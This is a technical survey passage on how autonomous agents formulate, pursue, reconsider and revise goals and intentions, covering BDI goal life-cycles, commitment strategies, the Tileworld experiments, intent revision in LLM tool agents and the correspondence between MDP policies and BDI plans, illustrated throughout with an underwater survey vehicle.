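C_g is the set of constraints, including those that came with the goal and those the agent has added. Hard constraints must always hold, while soft ones should hold if possible. X_g is the set of possible "expansions", or ways of achieving the goal, and x is the one the agent has chosen. An expansion is often a plan, but it can also be a simple rule or a change to the settings of a vehicle's controller. The goal's mode, o, records how far the goal has progressed.

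A goal normally moves through the life-cycle like this:

1. **Formulate.** The agent creates the goal with its initial constraints, such as "survey the region before dawn and keep 20% of the battery".
2. **Select.** It decides to pursue the goal, after checking that it has the necessary resources.
3. **Expand.** It generates one or more ways to achieve the goal, and predicts what should happen in each. The vehicle might compare north–south strips with east–west ones.
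4. **Commit.** It chooses one of them.
5. **Dispatch.** It starts to carry out its choice and sets the criteria for judging progress.
6. **Monitor.** It watches for notable events, which are events that affect the agent in some way.
7. **Evaluate.** If there is one, it works out how the event affects the goal.
8. **Finish.** If the expansion runs to completion, the agent marks the goal as finished.

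Roberts and colleagues use a vehicle that drifts off course to illustrate what an agent can do after evaluating an event. The vehicle is travelling from x to y through a current stronger than expected. It should stay within a preferred corridor (a soft constraint) and must stay within a wider box (a hard constraint).

- **Continue:** if the drift doesn't threaten the goal, the vehicle carries on.
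- **Adjust:** it can change its model of the world, for example by widening the corridor to match the drift it has observed. It then ignores drift within the new limits, but this does nothing to bring it back on course.
- **Repair:** it can alter the current plan, perhaps by allowing more time.
- **Re-expand:** if there is an obstacle in the way, it can discard the plan and look for a new one.
- **Defer:** if conditions are too poor at the moment, it can keep the goal for later.
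- **Reformulate:** it can abandon the goal and adopt a new one in its place.
- **Drop:** it can give up the goal without replacing it.

The list treats replanning and goal change as alternative responses to the same event. The first four responses leave the goal unchanged. Deferring the goal changes only when the agent pursues it, and the last two responses give it up. Roberts and colleagues give no general rule for choosing among them, so a designer has to decide how much drift justifies a repair and how much justifies abandoning the destination.

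### The survey in both life-cycles

Aha notes that the two life-cycles resemble each other. They line up roughly as follows.

| What happens to the goal | Harland and colleagues | Roberts and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes it up | Consider (Pending) | Formulate |
| The agent decides to pursue it | Activate (Active) | Select |
| The agent looks for a plan | Part of Active | Expand |
| The agent chooses among plans | No separate step | Commit |
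| The agent acts | Part of Active | Dispatch |
| The agent checks progress | Tests for success and failure | Monitor and evaluate |
| The plan fails | Find another plan, or drop the goal | Repair or re-expand |
| The agent puts it aside | Suspend | Defer |
| The agent replaces it | Drop it and consider another | Reformulate |
| The agent gives it up | Drop, or abort with clean-up | Drop |
| The goal is to keep a condition true | Monitoring, with recovery goals | No separate state |

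Harland and colleagues use "monitoring" to mean a state of a maintenance goal that currently needs no action, whereas Roberts and colleagues use it to mean part of carrying out any goal.

In the BDI version, the survey becomes active and the vehicle finds a plan for it. The vehicle's maintenance goal of staying out of range of hostile vessels is in the Monitoring state. A ping violates that condition, so the maintenance goal becomes active and produces the recovery goal of getting clear by way of the safe point. A rule attached to the survey suspends it whenever this happens. Once the hostile vessel is out of range, the recovery goal succeeds, the maintenance goal returns to Monitoring, and the vehicle can reactivate the survey.

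In the refinement version, the vehicle formulates and selects the survey goal, compares two patterns of strips, commits to one and dispatches it. The ping is a notable event. The vehicle evaluates it, defers the survey and formulates the goal of reaching the safe point, then takes that goal through the same steps. When the other vessel has gone, the vehicle selects the survey again. The survey's goal node still contains the deadline, so the vehicle can check whether there is time to finish before dawn. If there isn't, it could reformulate the goal to survey a smaller region.

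The BDI life-cycle handles the retreat more neatly because it has a state for standing goals such as safety and a procedure for stopping work cleanly. Roberts and colleagues can express safety as a constraint on the survey, but that constraint disappears if the vehicle drops the survey. Their life-cycle is better at recording why one plan was preferable to another and what the agent expected of the chosen plan, which makes it easier to notice trouble before the goal fails.

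Neither life-cycle handles several goals at once very well. Harland and colleagues let a designer write rules that link one goal to another, but someone has to foresee each conflict. Aha says that his group's agents with the refinement life-cycle assume a single goal node, and that he would like them to compare several before choosing one. An agent limited to one goal node could not keep the deferred survey in its life-cycle while it retreated.

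### Choosing among possible executions

In *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, Leask, Alechina and Logan present a model called GROVE. The agent considers the different sequences of actions it could carry out with its existing plans, and chooses the one it prefers. That choice determines which goals it is pursuing at any moment. The model has no pending or suspended states.

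Suppose the vehicle wants to survey a strip and photograph an object. The survey plan is to switch the sonar on and then survey. The photography plan is to switch the sonar off, because it interferes with the camera, and then take the photograph. There are six ways to interleave the two plans while keeping each in its proper order, but four of them fail. If the vehicle switches the sonar on, then off, and then tries to survey, for example, the second action has undone what the third one needs. Only two sequences work:

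- sonar on, survey, sonar off, photograph;
- sonar off, photograph, sonar on, survey.

Leask and colleagues call such sequences coherent. The agent also considers sequences that achieve only some of its goals, in case it can't achieve them all. It then ranks the coherent sequences by a preference relation supplied by the designer, which can account for priorities and costs.

In each cycle, a GROVE agent updates its beliefs B and its goals G. It finds the most preferred sequences that fit its history h, the list of steps it has already taken, and whose remaining steps are possible given B. It carries out the next action in one of these sequences and adds it to h. The history prevents the agent from repeating work needlessly. If the operator cancels the survey after the vehicle has completed it but before it has taken the photograph, the agent removes as few steps as possible from h and continues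 from there.

If the vehicle acquires the goal of reaching the safe point, and its preferences give safety priority, the best sequences begin with the retreat and continue with the survey. This in effect suspends the survey without a rule for doing so. A designer doesn't have to list every conflict between goals, because the agent finds conflicts by comparing what actions require with what other actions change.

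Leask and colleagues prove that an agent with Harland's life-cycle can reproduce anything a GROVE agent does, given the same goals and plans. A GROVE agent cannot reproduce everything an agent with Harland's life-cycle does. For example, Harland's rules would allow the vehicle to start a survey and a photograph whose steps undo each other, which GROVE forbids. Leask and colleagues therefore describe GROVE agents as "more rational".

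The proof assumes a world that changes only when the agent acts, complete beliefs, and actions that never fail. An agent has the least need to reconsider its goals under these conditions. GROVE can also run in a changing world, but it does not predict how the world will change, so it chooses the best sequence for the present situation and reconsiders in the next cycle. It also lacks maintenance goals and abort methods. New goals come only from users or other agents, so a vehicle out of radio contact would need another component to propose the retreat.

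Unlike in Harland's life-cycle, an agent in GROVE keeps a top-level goal that no sequence can achieve, in case circumstances improve. The vehicle that found nets across its region would therefore still survey the region if the nets disappeared.

The main practical difficulty is the number of sequences. Two plans of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and three such plans in about 5.5 trillion. Leask's doctoral thesis, *GROVE* (2021), proposes a bounded version that samples only some of the possible futures, and states conditions under which this version still commits to a rational one.

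Other researchers study the same problem under the name "intention progression". *Intention progression with temporally extended goals* gives the example of a rover that needs to visit two places but has enough charge to reach only one. It can achieve both goals only if it recharges first. An agent that considers one goal at a time might set off immediately and get stuck. Recent methods use Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones.

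### Estimating progress

An agent needs to estimate its progress towards a goal to decide whether to keep, repair or defer it. Harland's success and failure conditions distinguish a finished goal from a hopeless one, but not a survey that is nearly done from one that has hardly begun. GROVE's history would allow an agent to count completed steps, but this is misleading if "switch sonar on" is given the same weight as "survey the region".

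A better measure for a survey is the distance the vehicle still has to cover. Suppose the survey covers 40 km, the vehicle expects to travel at 4 km an hour, and the operator needs the results within 14 hours. The expected distance remaining after t hours is 40 − 4t. The vehicle can also set a minimum acceptable speed of 3 km an hour, which would finish the survey in about 13 hours 20 minutes.

After four hours, the vehicle should have 24 km left, and no more than 28. If a strong current has slowed it and 30 km remain, it has fallen below the acceptable rate. At its present speed the survey will take 16 hours. The deadline is ten hours away, so there is time to change the plan, request a second vehicle or choose a smaller region. An agent that checked only for failure would carry on until the deadline passed.

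### GRIM and the simulated disaster

Aha describes Goal Reasoning with Information Measures (GRIM), which uses this kind of estimate to run the refinement life-cycle. In a simulated disaster, GRIM controls two vehicles that have to find an important local official and set up communications. They have to search an airport and two office buildings, and each search is a separate goal. GRIM measures progress only by the remaining uncertainty about an area, which it approximates by the length of the search pattern left to cover.

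GRIM formulates each goal with a limit on how much uncertainty may remain at each point in time. It selects one goal, in this case the airport, and expands it into four plans, which use one or two vehicles at normal or fast speed. Each plan has a curve predicting how uncertainty will fall over time. GRIM commits to one plan, sets a worst-case curve alongside the predicted one, and dispatches the vehicles.

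If progress reaches the plan's worst-case curve, GRIM evaluates the goal. It drops the goal as completed if the search is finished, or as failed if the search has broken the goal's limits. If the search has only fallen behind that curve, GRIM tries to resolve the problem. It may repair the plan by changing its settings, or expand the goal again and choose a different plan.

Aha's group tested GRIM with and without these resolving strategies. Aha reports that the strategies improved its performance and enabled it to complete more goals in uncertain and changing conditions, but gives no figures. Some improvement is expected because a version that can't respond when a search falls behind has fewer chances to recover. The strategies Aha describes are mostly changes of plan, such as repairing or replacing the plan for searching the airport, and the test doesn't isolate the value of giving up the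 airport search for a more urgent goal.

The single measure makes GRIM's decisions easier for an operator to follow, because each one corresponds to a point on a graph. But the length of the remaining search pattern is only a rough guide to what the vehicles have learned. A vehicle with a broken camera would follow its route and report steadily falling uncertainty without seeing anything. Aha suggests tracking the area the sensors have actually covered. He also suggests that GRIM should account for how likely the official is to be in each place before choosing where to search, since even a perfect search of the airport is little use if the official is in one of the office buildings.

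## When to keep an intention and when to reconsider it

An agent that can suspend or drop its goals also needs to know when to consider doing so. If the survey vehicle stopped every minute to work out whether its survey was still worthwhile, it would get little surveying done, but if it never reconsidered, it might spend all night surveying a region that the convoy no longer needed.

A commitment strategy specifies what an agent must believe before it may give up an intention, but designers must also choose how often the agent checks whether those conditions hold. For example, a vehicle that is allowed to abandon an impossible survey may continue it anyway if it never checks whether the survey is still possible.

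### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

In *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) describe an agent's commitment to a goal by when the agent can drop it. An agent with a persistent goal keeps it until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. In a weaker version, called relativised commitment, the agent may also drop the goal if some further condition holds. For the survey, that condition could be that the convoy has taken another route.

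Cohen and Levesque define intentions in terms of beliefs and goals. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intentions as a separate kind of state, which lets them write different rules for keeping one. In their logic the future branches, and "optional ◇φ" means that φ eventually becomes true on at least one branch. BEL and GOAL mark what the agent believes and what it has as a goal. If φ is "the region is surveyed", their three commitment strategies work like this:

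| Strategy | The agent keeps its intention until | Nets close the region | The convoy changes route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ) | Keeps the survey | Keeps the survey |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) or not BEL(optional ◇φ) | Drops it | Keeps the survey |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) or not GOAL(optional ◇φ) | Drops it | Drops it, if the survey is no longer a goal |

Rao and Georgeff require an agent to believe that its goals are possible, so the open-minded vehicle drops the survey when nets close the region. The same requirement makes blind commitment seem odd, because an agent's intentions must be among its goals. A blindly committed vehicle can therefore keep its intention only by continuing to believe that the region is open.

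Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention for ever. From this they prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded. They acknowledge that the result does not depend on whether the agent acts on its intentions, and the belief may be false. The proof is little help with a vehicle facing nets, because the assumption rules out the possibility that the vehicle keeps trying indefinitely.

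Of the three strategies, only open-minded commitment can handle the convoy, but it doesn't specify how the vehicle's goals should change when the news arrives.

Designers can also combine strategies. Rao and Georgeff suggest an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. Such a vehicle could give up the survey, but until it did, it would not reconsider its pattern of strips unless the pattern became impossible.

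### Bold and cautious agents

A bold agent reconsiders its intentions only after finishing its current plan, while a cautious agent reconsiders them at every step. Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, point out that deliberation is useful only when it changes the agent's intentions. Otherwise the agent has spent time confirming a decision it had already made. The agent usually can't tell in advance whether deliberation will change its intentions.

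Which policy is better depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose the vehicle is ten hours away from an object that looks like a mine. In each hour of travel, another vessel clears the object with probability q. A bold vehicle travels for the full ten hours and then finds out whether the object is still there. A cautious vehicle surfaces for 12 minutes at the end of every hour to listen for news, and turns to other work as soon as it hears that the object has been cleared.

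If nothing happens during the stops, both vehicles have the same chance of finding the object, (1 − q)¹⁰, so the better policy is the one that takes less time on average. The bold vehicle always takes 10 hours. The cautious vehicle takes 1.2 hours for each hour of travel, and it travels for (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)/q hours on average. The last column of the table gives the results for stops that take a full hour each.

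| Chance per hour that the object goes | Bold | Cautious, 12-minute stops | Cautious, one-hour stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 hours | 11.5 hours | 19.1 hours |
| 5% | 10 hours | 9.6 hours | 16.1 hours |
| 10% | 10 hours | 7.8 hours | 13.0 hours |
| 20% | 10 hours | 5.4 hours | 8.9 hours |

Caution is the better policy when the chance of change exceeds about 4% an hour if stops are short, or about 17% an hour if each stop lasts an hour.

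### The Tileworld experiments

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing such policies. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear at random. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy to depend on the environment, so they made both the agent and the world adjustable.

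Their agent used the filter and override that Bratman and colleagues had proposed. By default it ignored any hole other than the one it was trying to fill. It reconsidered only if a new hole was worth at least a set number of points more than its current one. An agent heading for a 7-point hole could ignore a 2-point hole but stop to consider a 9-point one.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simpler version without tiles, in which the agent fills a hole by walking to it. The agent can see the whole grid and plans a route to one hole at a time. Kinny and Georgeff varied three things:

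- dynamism, which is the number of steps the world takes for each step the agent takes;
- planning cost, which is the time the agent needs to make a plan;
- how often the agent reconsiders, which could be at every step, after a fixed number of steps, or only at the end of a plan.

Bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. Simari and Parsons add that performance depended on how much information an agent had and how reliably its actions worked.

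Schut and Wooldridge later compared bold and cautious agents on a 20-by-20 grid, running 25 trials of 15,000 time steps for each setting. They measured an agent's effectiveness as its score divided by the highest score it could have achieved. When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective up to a dynamism of about 28, and the cautious agent was more effective above that.

The holes in these experiments lasted between 240 and 960 time steps. At a dynamism of 28, that is about 9 to 34 of the agent's moves, and crossing the grid takes up to 19. A bold agent could therefore easily arrive after its hole had disappeared. Slower planning hurt the cautious agent most, because it made a new plan after every move.

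These results support the general trade-off, but the crossover at 28 is specific to this grid. The agents also had an unusually easy decision, since every hole was worth the same and they could see all of them without effort. The survey vehicle would have to compare different kinds of goals, such as finishing a survey and avoiding a hostile vessel, based on a few sounds.

### Reconsideration as a decision

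A designer choosing between a bold and a cautious agent needs to know in advance how fast the world will change. Schut and Wooldridge wanted the agent to adjust its own level of commitment as it ran. They adapted an idea from Russell and Wefald, who treated deliberation as another action an agent can choose.

By default, the agent carries out a, the next action in its plan. If it deliberates instead, it may find a better action, a′, but it loses some time:

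value of deliberating = U(a′) − U(a) − cost of the time taken

Here U is the estimated utility of an action. The agent deliberates if the result is positive and otherwise continues with its plan. It can't know a′ before it deliberates, so it has to estimate the benefit from what it knows about how the world changes.

For Tileworld, Schut and Wooldridge used a simple estimate to decide when the agent should deliberate. The agent divides its average distance from the squares on the grid by the number of holes that have probably appeared since it last deliberated. If its current hole is closer than the result, it keeps going, and otherwise it deliberates.

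Suppose the average distance is 10 squares and the current hole is 6 squares away. If one new hole has probably appeared, the agent compares 6 with 10 and keeps going. If two have probably appeared, it compares 6 with 5 and deliberates. The closer the agent is to its hole, the more new holes it takes to make it deliberate, which seems sensible.

When planning took no time, this adaptive agent was more effective than both the bold and the cautious agent at every level of dynamism. As planning took longer, its effectiveness fell to about that of the bold agent, but it still made far fewer moves, which would matter for a vehicle with a limited battery.

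The rule may be partly responsible for the loss of that advantage. In the general formula, the time deliberation takes counts against it, but the Tileworld rule has no term for planning time. Schut and Wooldridge found that their agent became less committed to its plans as planning became slower. They explain that more can happen while the agent is planning, so planning again soon becomes more attractive. But an agent that also counted planning time would have had a reason to plan less often.

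Schut and Wooldridge also gave the agent accurate, fixed statistics about how often holes appear. They acknowledge that this is demanding and suggest that an agent could learn the statistics instead. The designers of a survey vehicle, for example, would rarely know how often hostile vessels turn up in a particular strait.

Simari and Parsons report that Schut and Wooldridge later used an MDP to decide when an agent should reconsider its intentions. That MDP covers only the choice between thinking and acting, whereas an MDP for the whole Tileworld would have to cover the choice of every move.

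*The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2002) also describes methods for deciding how long an agent should think, rather than whether it should think at all. These methods suit problems where the answer improves the longer the agent works on it. A vehicle could use one to decide how many minutes to spend looking for a shorter survey route.

### A cheap test for reconsidering

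An agent gains nothing from a test for reconsideration that takes as much work as deliberation, since it could simply deliberate every time. Cariani (2024), in *Intention reconsideration in artificial agents*, concludes from this that any useful test must sometimes be wrong. If a quick test always predicted what the agent would decide, the agent would not need to deliberate.

Cariani finds that earlier tests either require too much computation or are too closely tied to one task. For instance, comparing the points for two holes works only if the agent is trying to maximise its score. Suppose the agent instead wants to reach 100 points as quickly as possible, has 99, and is heading for a 5-point hole. If a 1-point hole opens next to the agent, that hole is a better target, but an agent that compares points would keep heading for the 5-point hole.

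He also doubts that Schut and Wooldridge's estimate measures the value of deliberation, because it leaves out where the new holes are and what they are worth. He thinks their agent simply responds to a couple of noticeable features of its surroundings. The experiments show that this can work well in Tileworld, but they don't show which features an agent should use elsewhere.

Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider its intention when a conflicting option has enough value in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. For the survey vehicle, safety could be one such respect. A ping makes retreating much more valuable for safety, so the vehicle should consider retreating, even though it hasn't yet worked out how much battery power that would use or whether it could finish the survey afterwards.

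A false alarm wastes only some thinking time, because the vehicle can reconsider the survey and still continue it. A missed alarm is more serious. News of the convoy might not trigger the test, since the vehicle may need to reason about the purpose of the survey before it can recognize that another task has become more valuable. The designer still has to choose which features the vehicle monitors and how strong a signal should trigger reconsideration.

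An agent has good reason to recheck an intention before acting on it if the check takes little computation and a mistake would be hard to undo. *Proactive AI* (Yang, 2026) describes a chat system that can plan messages days in advance. If a user mentions an interview tomorrow, the system may plan a message for the morning to wish them luck. Before it sends any planned message, it has to reconsider it in light of everything the user has written since. If the user has said that the interview was called off, the system can cancel or rewrite the message.

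### What to keep after a change of goal

An agent that changes its goal also has to decide what to do with the work it has already finished. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (Chowdhury, 2026) examines this problem for LLM agents that use software tools. Chowdhury proposes that when a user revises a request, the agent should decide whether to keep, patch or discard each finished result. Starting again would repeat work whose results are still valid, while carrying on as before would answer the old request.

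Suppose an agent looking for a hotel has run a search, filtered the results by location, and then filtered them by rating. The right response depends on how the user revises the request:

- If the user also wants the agent to check reviews, it keeps all three results and adds a step.
- If the user no longer cares about a high rating, it drops the rating filter and patches the next step, which ranks the hotels, to cover the longer list.
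- If the user would rather be near the airport, it keeps the original search but discards both filtered lists.

In the airport example, the list filtered by rating is no longer valid, because the agent made it from hotels in the old location. This is easy to miss because the user hasn't changed the rating requirement.

Chowdhury proves that no fixed rule with only a local view of each result can always avoid this kind of mistake without wasting work. A local view includes which requirement a result directly depends on and whether the user changed that requirement, but not whether the earlier results used to produce the result are still valid.

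The proof compares two cases in which the user changes the location and the rule must determine what to do with a result that depends directly on the rating requirement. In the first case, the earlier result it was made from also depends only on the rating, so both results are still valid. In the second, the earlier result depends on the location, so both are out of date. The rule has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. If it keeps the result, it will sometimes reuse an outdated one, and if it patches or discards the result, it will sometimes do unnecessary work.

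A better method is to ask a language model only once what the user has changed. An ordinary program then finds every result that depends on the change, either directly or through earlier results, and a planner works out the cheapest way to finish. Chowdhury proves that this method is both safe, in that it never reuses an outdated result, and cost-optimal, under three conditions:

- the agent has recorded every requirement that each result depends on;
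- the model correctly identifies what the user changed;
- the planner always finds the cheapest valid way to complete the task.

### How much an agent can save

Chowdhury tested these ideas on 1,080 revisions of travel-planning tasks from a benchmark called CostBench. Choosing whether to keep, patch or discard results cost 43% less on average than starting again, and every answer was correct. Keeping everything gave the right answer in only 67% of cases. The 43% saving comes from a fixed rule that was given the correct description of each revision, so it is what an agent that makes no mistakes could save.

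The language model GPT-4o achieved 44% of the available saving when it judged each result separately. When it classified the whole revision once, it achieved the full saving on revisions written to a standard template and 90% on paraphrased ones. Its mistakes on the paraphrased revisions were all on the safe side, because it discarded valid results but never reused outdated ones.

Chowdhury also built 188 artificial tasks in which results often depend on one another. The table shows the share of the available saving that each model recovered.

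| Model | Judges each result separately | Also told whether the earlier results are valid | Classifies the revision once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28% | 52% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 15% | 100% |

The information in the middle column is in principle enough for a perfect decision, so the models' remaining losses there come from poor reasoning. These are older models, and newer ones might do better with the same information. But the proof about local views would still hold for a better model, because the rule in that proof lacks the information it needs.

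The artificial tasks were meant to expose this weakness, and they don't show how common it is. On a third set of tasks, GPT-4o recovered 98.5% of the available saving when it judged results separately, and it reused an outdated result in one of 150 cases.

Chowdhury also ran 120 trials in which GPT-5 used real tools. The agent succeeded 11% of the time whether it started again or kept both its finished work and the full conversation. When it kept the work but replaced the conversation with a summary of what it had done and what remained, it succeeded 52% of the time. This fits the DynaRev finding that agents do better if they keep their progress and receive a clear statement of the current goal.

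The conditions for the proof are realistic for a travel-planning program that records each step, but harder to meet elsewhere. If an agent isn't sure what a result depends on, it can safely treat the result as depending on everything, but it will then discard more than it needs to. The method also doesn't cover revisions that arrive while a tool is still running, or actions that the agent can't undo, such as the survey vehicle dropping a marker buoy in the wrong place.

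The revisions in the study were also templates or paraphrases, not messages from real users. The method handles only changes to the request. If a storm moved the mines after the vehicle had surveyed a strip, that survey would be outdated, and the vehicle would not detect this by classifying a message from its operator.

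## How intentions correspond to policies in a Markov decision process

An agent that follows a policy never needs to reconsider, because the policy contains an action for every state the agent could end up in. A BDI agent commits to one plan and has to reconsider when the plan goes wrong. *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture* (Simari and Parsons, 2006) describes the conditions under which the two can behave identically.

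### Two descriptions of the same agent

Schut, Wooldridge and Parsons (2002), in *On Partially Observable MDPs and BDI Models*, had already suggested that a designer could describe a BDI agent and use the description to specify a POMDP. They thought this would be more intuitive than writing the POMDP directly. Simari and Parsons compare the two kinds of agent part by part, using two tuples:

- MDP agent: ⟨S, A, T, R, P, Π⟩
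- BDI agent: ⟨S, A, T, B, D, I, Del, M⟩

The BDI agent and the MDP agent have the same states S, actions A and transition function T because they act in the same world. P is a probability distribution over states. Like the BDI agent's beliefs B, it is used to identify the current state.

The MDP agent also has a reward function R and a set of policies Π. The BDI agent has desires D, intentions I, a deliberation component Del that chooses the intentions, and a means-ends reasoner M that finds plans for them. Simari and Parsons compare policies with intentions, setting rewards and desires aside because rewards only serve to determine a policy and desires are only a step towards an intention.

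An intention here is again a state to reach. An intention-plan, or i-plan, is a sequence of actions for reaching that state from a particular starting point, so one intention can have many i-plans.

### From a policy to a plan

A six-square grid can illustrate the mapping. The survey vehicle starts at D and has to reach an object at C, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the task.

```
A   B   C
D   E   F
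```

The vehicle moves one square at a time. When it tries to go east from D or E, one time in five a current carries it one square north instead. All its other moves succeed. One optimal policy is to go north from F and east from everywhere else. Under this policy the vehicle always reaches C in three moves, because A is as close to C as E is, and B is as close as F, so the current never lengthens the trip.

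Simari and Parsons' first algorithm extracts a plan from a policy. It starts in the current state, looks up the policy's action for that state, assumes the most likely result, and repeats this until it reaches a state with a higher value than its neighbours. Reaching that state becomes the intention, and the actions along the way become the plan. From D, the algorithm passes through E and F to C, so the intention is to be at C and the plan is ⟨east, east, north⟩.

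A plan obeys a policy if it prescribes the same action as the policy in every state the agent expects to visit. This plan obeys the policy above. A policy conforms to a plan if it prescribes the plan's actions in the states that actually result from carrying out the plan. If the current pushes the vehicle from D to A, its second move takes it to B. There the plan prescribes north but the policy prescribes east, so the policy does not conform to the plan on that run.

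The extracted plan is less reliable than the policy it came from. It works only if both eastward moves succeed, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Otherwise, the vehicle has to detect the problem and make a new plan. Simari and Parsons acknowledge that the extraction has little practical use, because an agent that already has an optimal policy can follow it.

In *Constructing BDI Plans from Optimal POMDP Policies*, Pereira, Gonçalves and colleagues (2008) keep the whole policy instead of a single path. They start with a policy graph, in which each node contains an action and each possible observation leads to another node. Their algorithm turns the graph into AgentSpeak rules, so that a BDI interpreter can run the policy.

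They tested it on a standard problem in which an agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. The agent can listen before it opens a door, and what it hears is correct 85% of the time. The optimal policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other, and then open the door where it heard the tiger less often.

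In 100 runs, the agent chose the correct door 79.5% of the time, which Pereira and colleagues say they expected because of listening errors. But the policy should do much better, because when one side leads by two reports, the tiger is on that side with a probability of 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 97%. The test therefore does not confirm that the translated plans reproduce the policy.

The translation also loses much of what makes a BDI program useful. The resulting goals have names like "State(3)", which refer to nodes in the graph, so a designer could not tell from such a goal what the agent was trying to achieve or when the goal had become pointless.

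### Reading intentions from behaviour

Some researchers look for intentions in agents that were not built with any. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) estimates from observation how likely an agent is to take each action in each state. It then measures an intention as the total probability of all the paths that end with the agent fulfilling a desire. Suppose the vehicle has a 0.6 chance of reaching its region directly and a 0.2 chance of reaching it by a detour, and a 0.9 chance of surveying the region once it arrives. Its intention to survey would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72.

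A high score of this kind may be due more to the agent's surroundings than to its choices. For example, a strong current might carry the vehicle to a safe point whatever it did. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) and Cano Córdoba's doctoral thesis, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), therefore use two measures. Agency is how much the agent's choices could affect the outcome. The intention quotient compares the agent's policy with the policies that would make the outcome most and least likely.

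Neither measure shows what the agent believed. For example, a vehicle that heads straight for a hostile vessel may have mistaken it for a fishing boat. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* acknowledges this as a limitation of studying policies.

### From plans to a policy

Simari and Parsons' second algorithm works in the opposite direction, from a plan to a policy. It gives each state along the plan a value equal to the state's position in the plan multiplied by the plan's utility. If the plan ⟨east, east, north⟩ has a utility of 1, then D gets 1, E gets 2, F gets 3 and the goal C gets 4. These values mark a path for the vehicle to follow, but A and B have a value of 0, so the vehicle has no guidance there.

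Value iteration, a standard method for solving MDPs, fills the gap by repeatedly giving each state the discounted value of its best neighbour. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first round gives B a value of 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, because it is next to C. A gets only 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, from D, so a vehicle that drifted to A would go back south to rejoin the path. In the second round, A gets 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 from B, so the vehicle would go east instead.

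The agent can stop this process at any time and still have a usable policy. In the early rounds, a vehicle that strays from its planned path returns to it by the shortest route, and in later rounds it finds better routes to the goal.

Simari and Parsons's fourth proposition is that the resulting policy conforms to the plans it came from. The grid shows two conditions for this. First, the vehicle must take the plan's actions while it is on the planned path. Simari and Parsons describe the values as a reward function, but if the vehicle could collect them repeatedly, it would do better to shuttle between E and F than to finish. With reliable moves, going north from F would earn 3 and end the task, while shuttling would be worth about 9.5.

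Second, different plans must not require different actions in the same state. Suppose the vehicle also has a plan to return from C to D, ⟨south, west, west⟩. The algorithm continues numbering where the first plan ended, so going west from E gets a value of 6, compared with 2 for going east. A vehicle at D would go back and forth between D and E for ever.

This happens because the action a policy gives depends only on the current state, while the next action in a plan also depends on how much of the plan the agent has completed. The designer can fix this by adding a state variable that records whether the vehicle has visited the object. "At E, outward bound" and "at E, homeward bound" are then different states, and each can have its own action.

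Even a correct policy of this kind represents only the agent's current intentions. If the vehicle reconsiders and adopts a new intention, the policy may no longer be valid. Simari and Parsons note that a designer could avoid this by working out what the BDI agent would intend and do in every state and recording the actions in a single policy. But this would take at least as much computation as solving the MDP directly.

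They suggest a more practical use for plans, which is to divide a large problem into smaller ones. A robot crossing a building could plan a route from room to room, as BDI agents with fairly abstract plans already do. It could then solve a separate, much smaller MDP for moving within each room. They had not yet tested this.

### When a BDI agent's plans are optimal

Simari and Parsons' other three propositions all conclude that a BDI agent's plans obey an optimal policy, but they make different assumptions.

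| Proposition | World | What the BDI agent must choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent can see the state, and every action has one result | The intention with the highest reward, then the plan with the highest reward |
| 2 | The agent can see the state, but actions can have several results | The intention and the plan with the highest expected utility |
| 3 | The agent cannot see the state directly, and actions can have several results | As in proposition 2, using a probability distribution over states |

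All three also assume that both agents consider equally good options in the same order. Otherwise, one agent might go left around an obstacle and the other right, even though both routes are equally good.

The proofs are short because they assume that Del chooses the best intention and M chooses the best plan for it, so the agent does what the optimal policy would do. For the third proposition, Simari and Parsons treat each probability distribution as a state in a larger space and apply the second proposition there.

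A standard BDI agent chooses its intention before it has a plan, so it does not yet know how many actions the intention will take or how likely it is to succeed. Suppose one object gives a reward of 10 and takes ten moves to reach, while another gives 8 and takes two. With a discount factor of 0.9, their values are 10 × 0.9⁹ = 3.9 and 8 × 0.9 = 7.2. An agent that compared only the rewards would wrongly choose the first object. To choose correctly, it would have to plan a route to every candidate first, and it would lose much of the time that committing to an intention was supposed to save.

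Simari and Parsons recognise this problem and give it as the reason that BDI agents struggle to behave optimally.

A BDI agent and an MDP agent can also choose differently because they value plans differently. In one example, Simari and Parsons value a plan by dividing each reward by the number of the step at which it arrives and adding the results. A reward of 10 at step 5 then scores 2, and a reward of 3 at step 1 scores 3. If either reward ends the task, an MDP with a discount factor of 0.9 values them at 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 and 3. The BDI agent would therefore take the smaller reward, while the MDP agent would wait for the larger one. Simari and Parsons say that other valuations are possible, but their propositions require one that ranks plans in the same order as the MDP.

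The second proposition also depends on what "the best plan" means. Suppose that going north from D in the six-square grid uses extra power, which reduces the reward by 0.01. The optimal policy now starts by going east and is worth 0.81, because it reaches C in three moves wherever the current takes the vehicle. A fixed sequence of actions cannot adapt to the current, so the best fixed plan is to go north and then east twice, which always reaches C and is worth 0.80. The plan ⟨east, east, north⟩ is worth only about 0.52.

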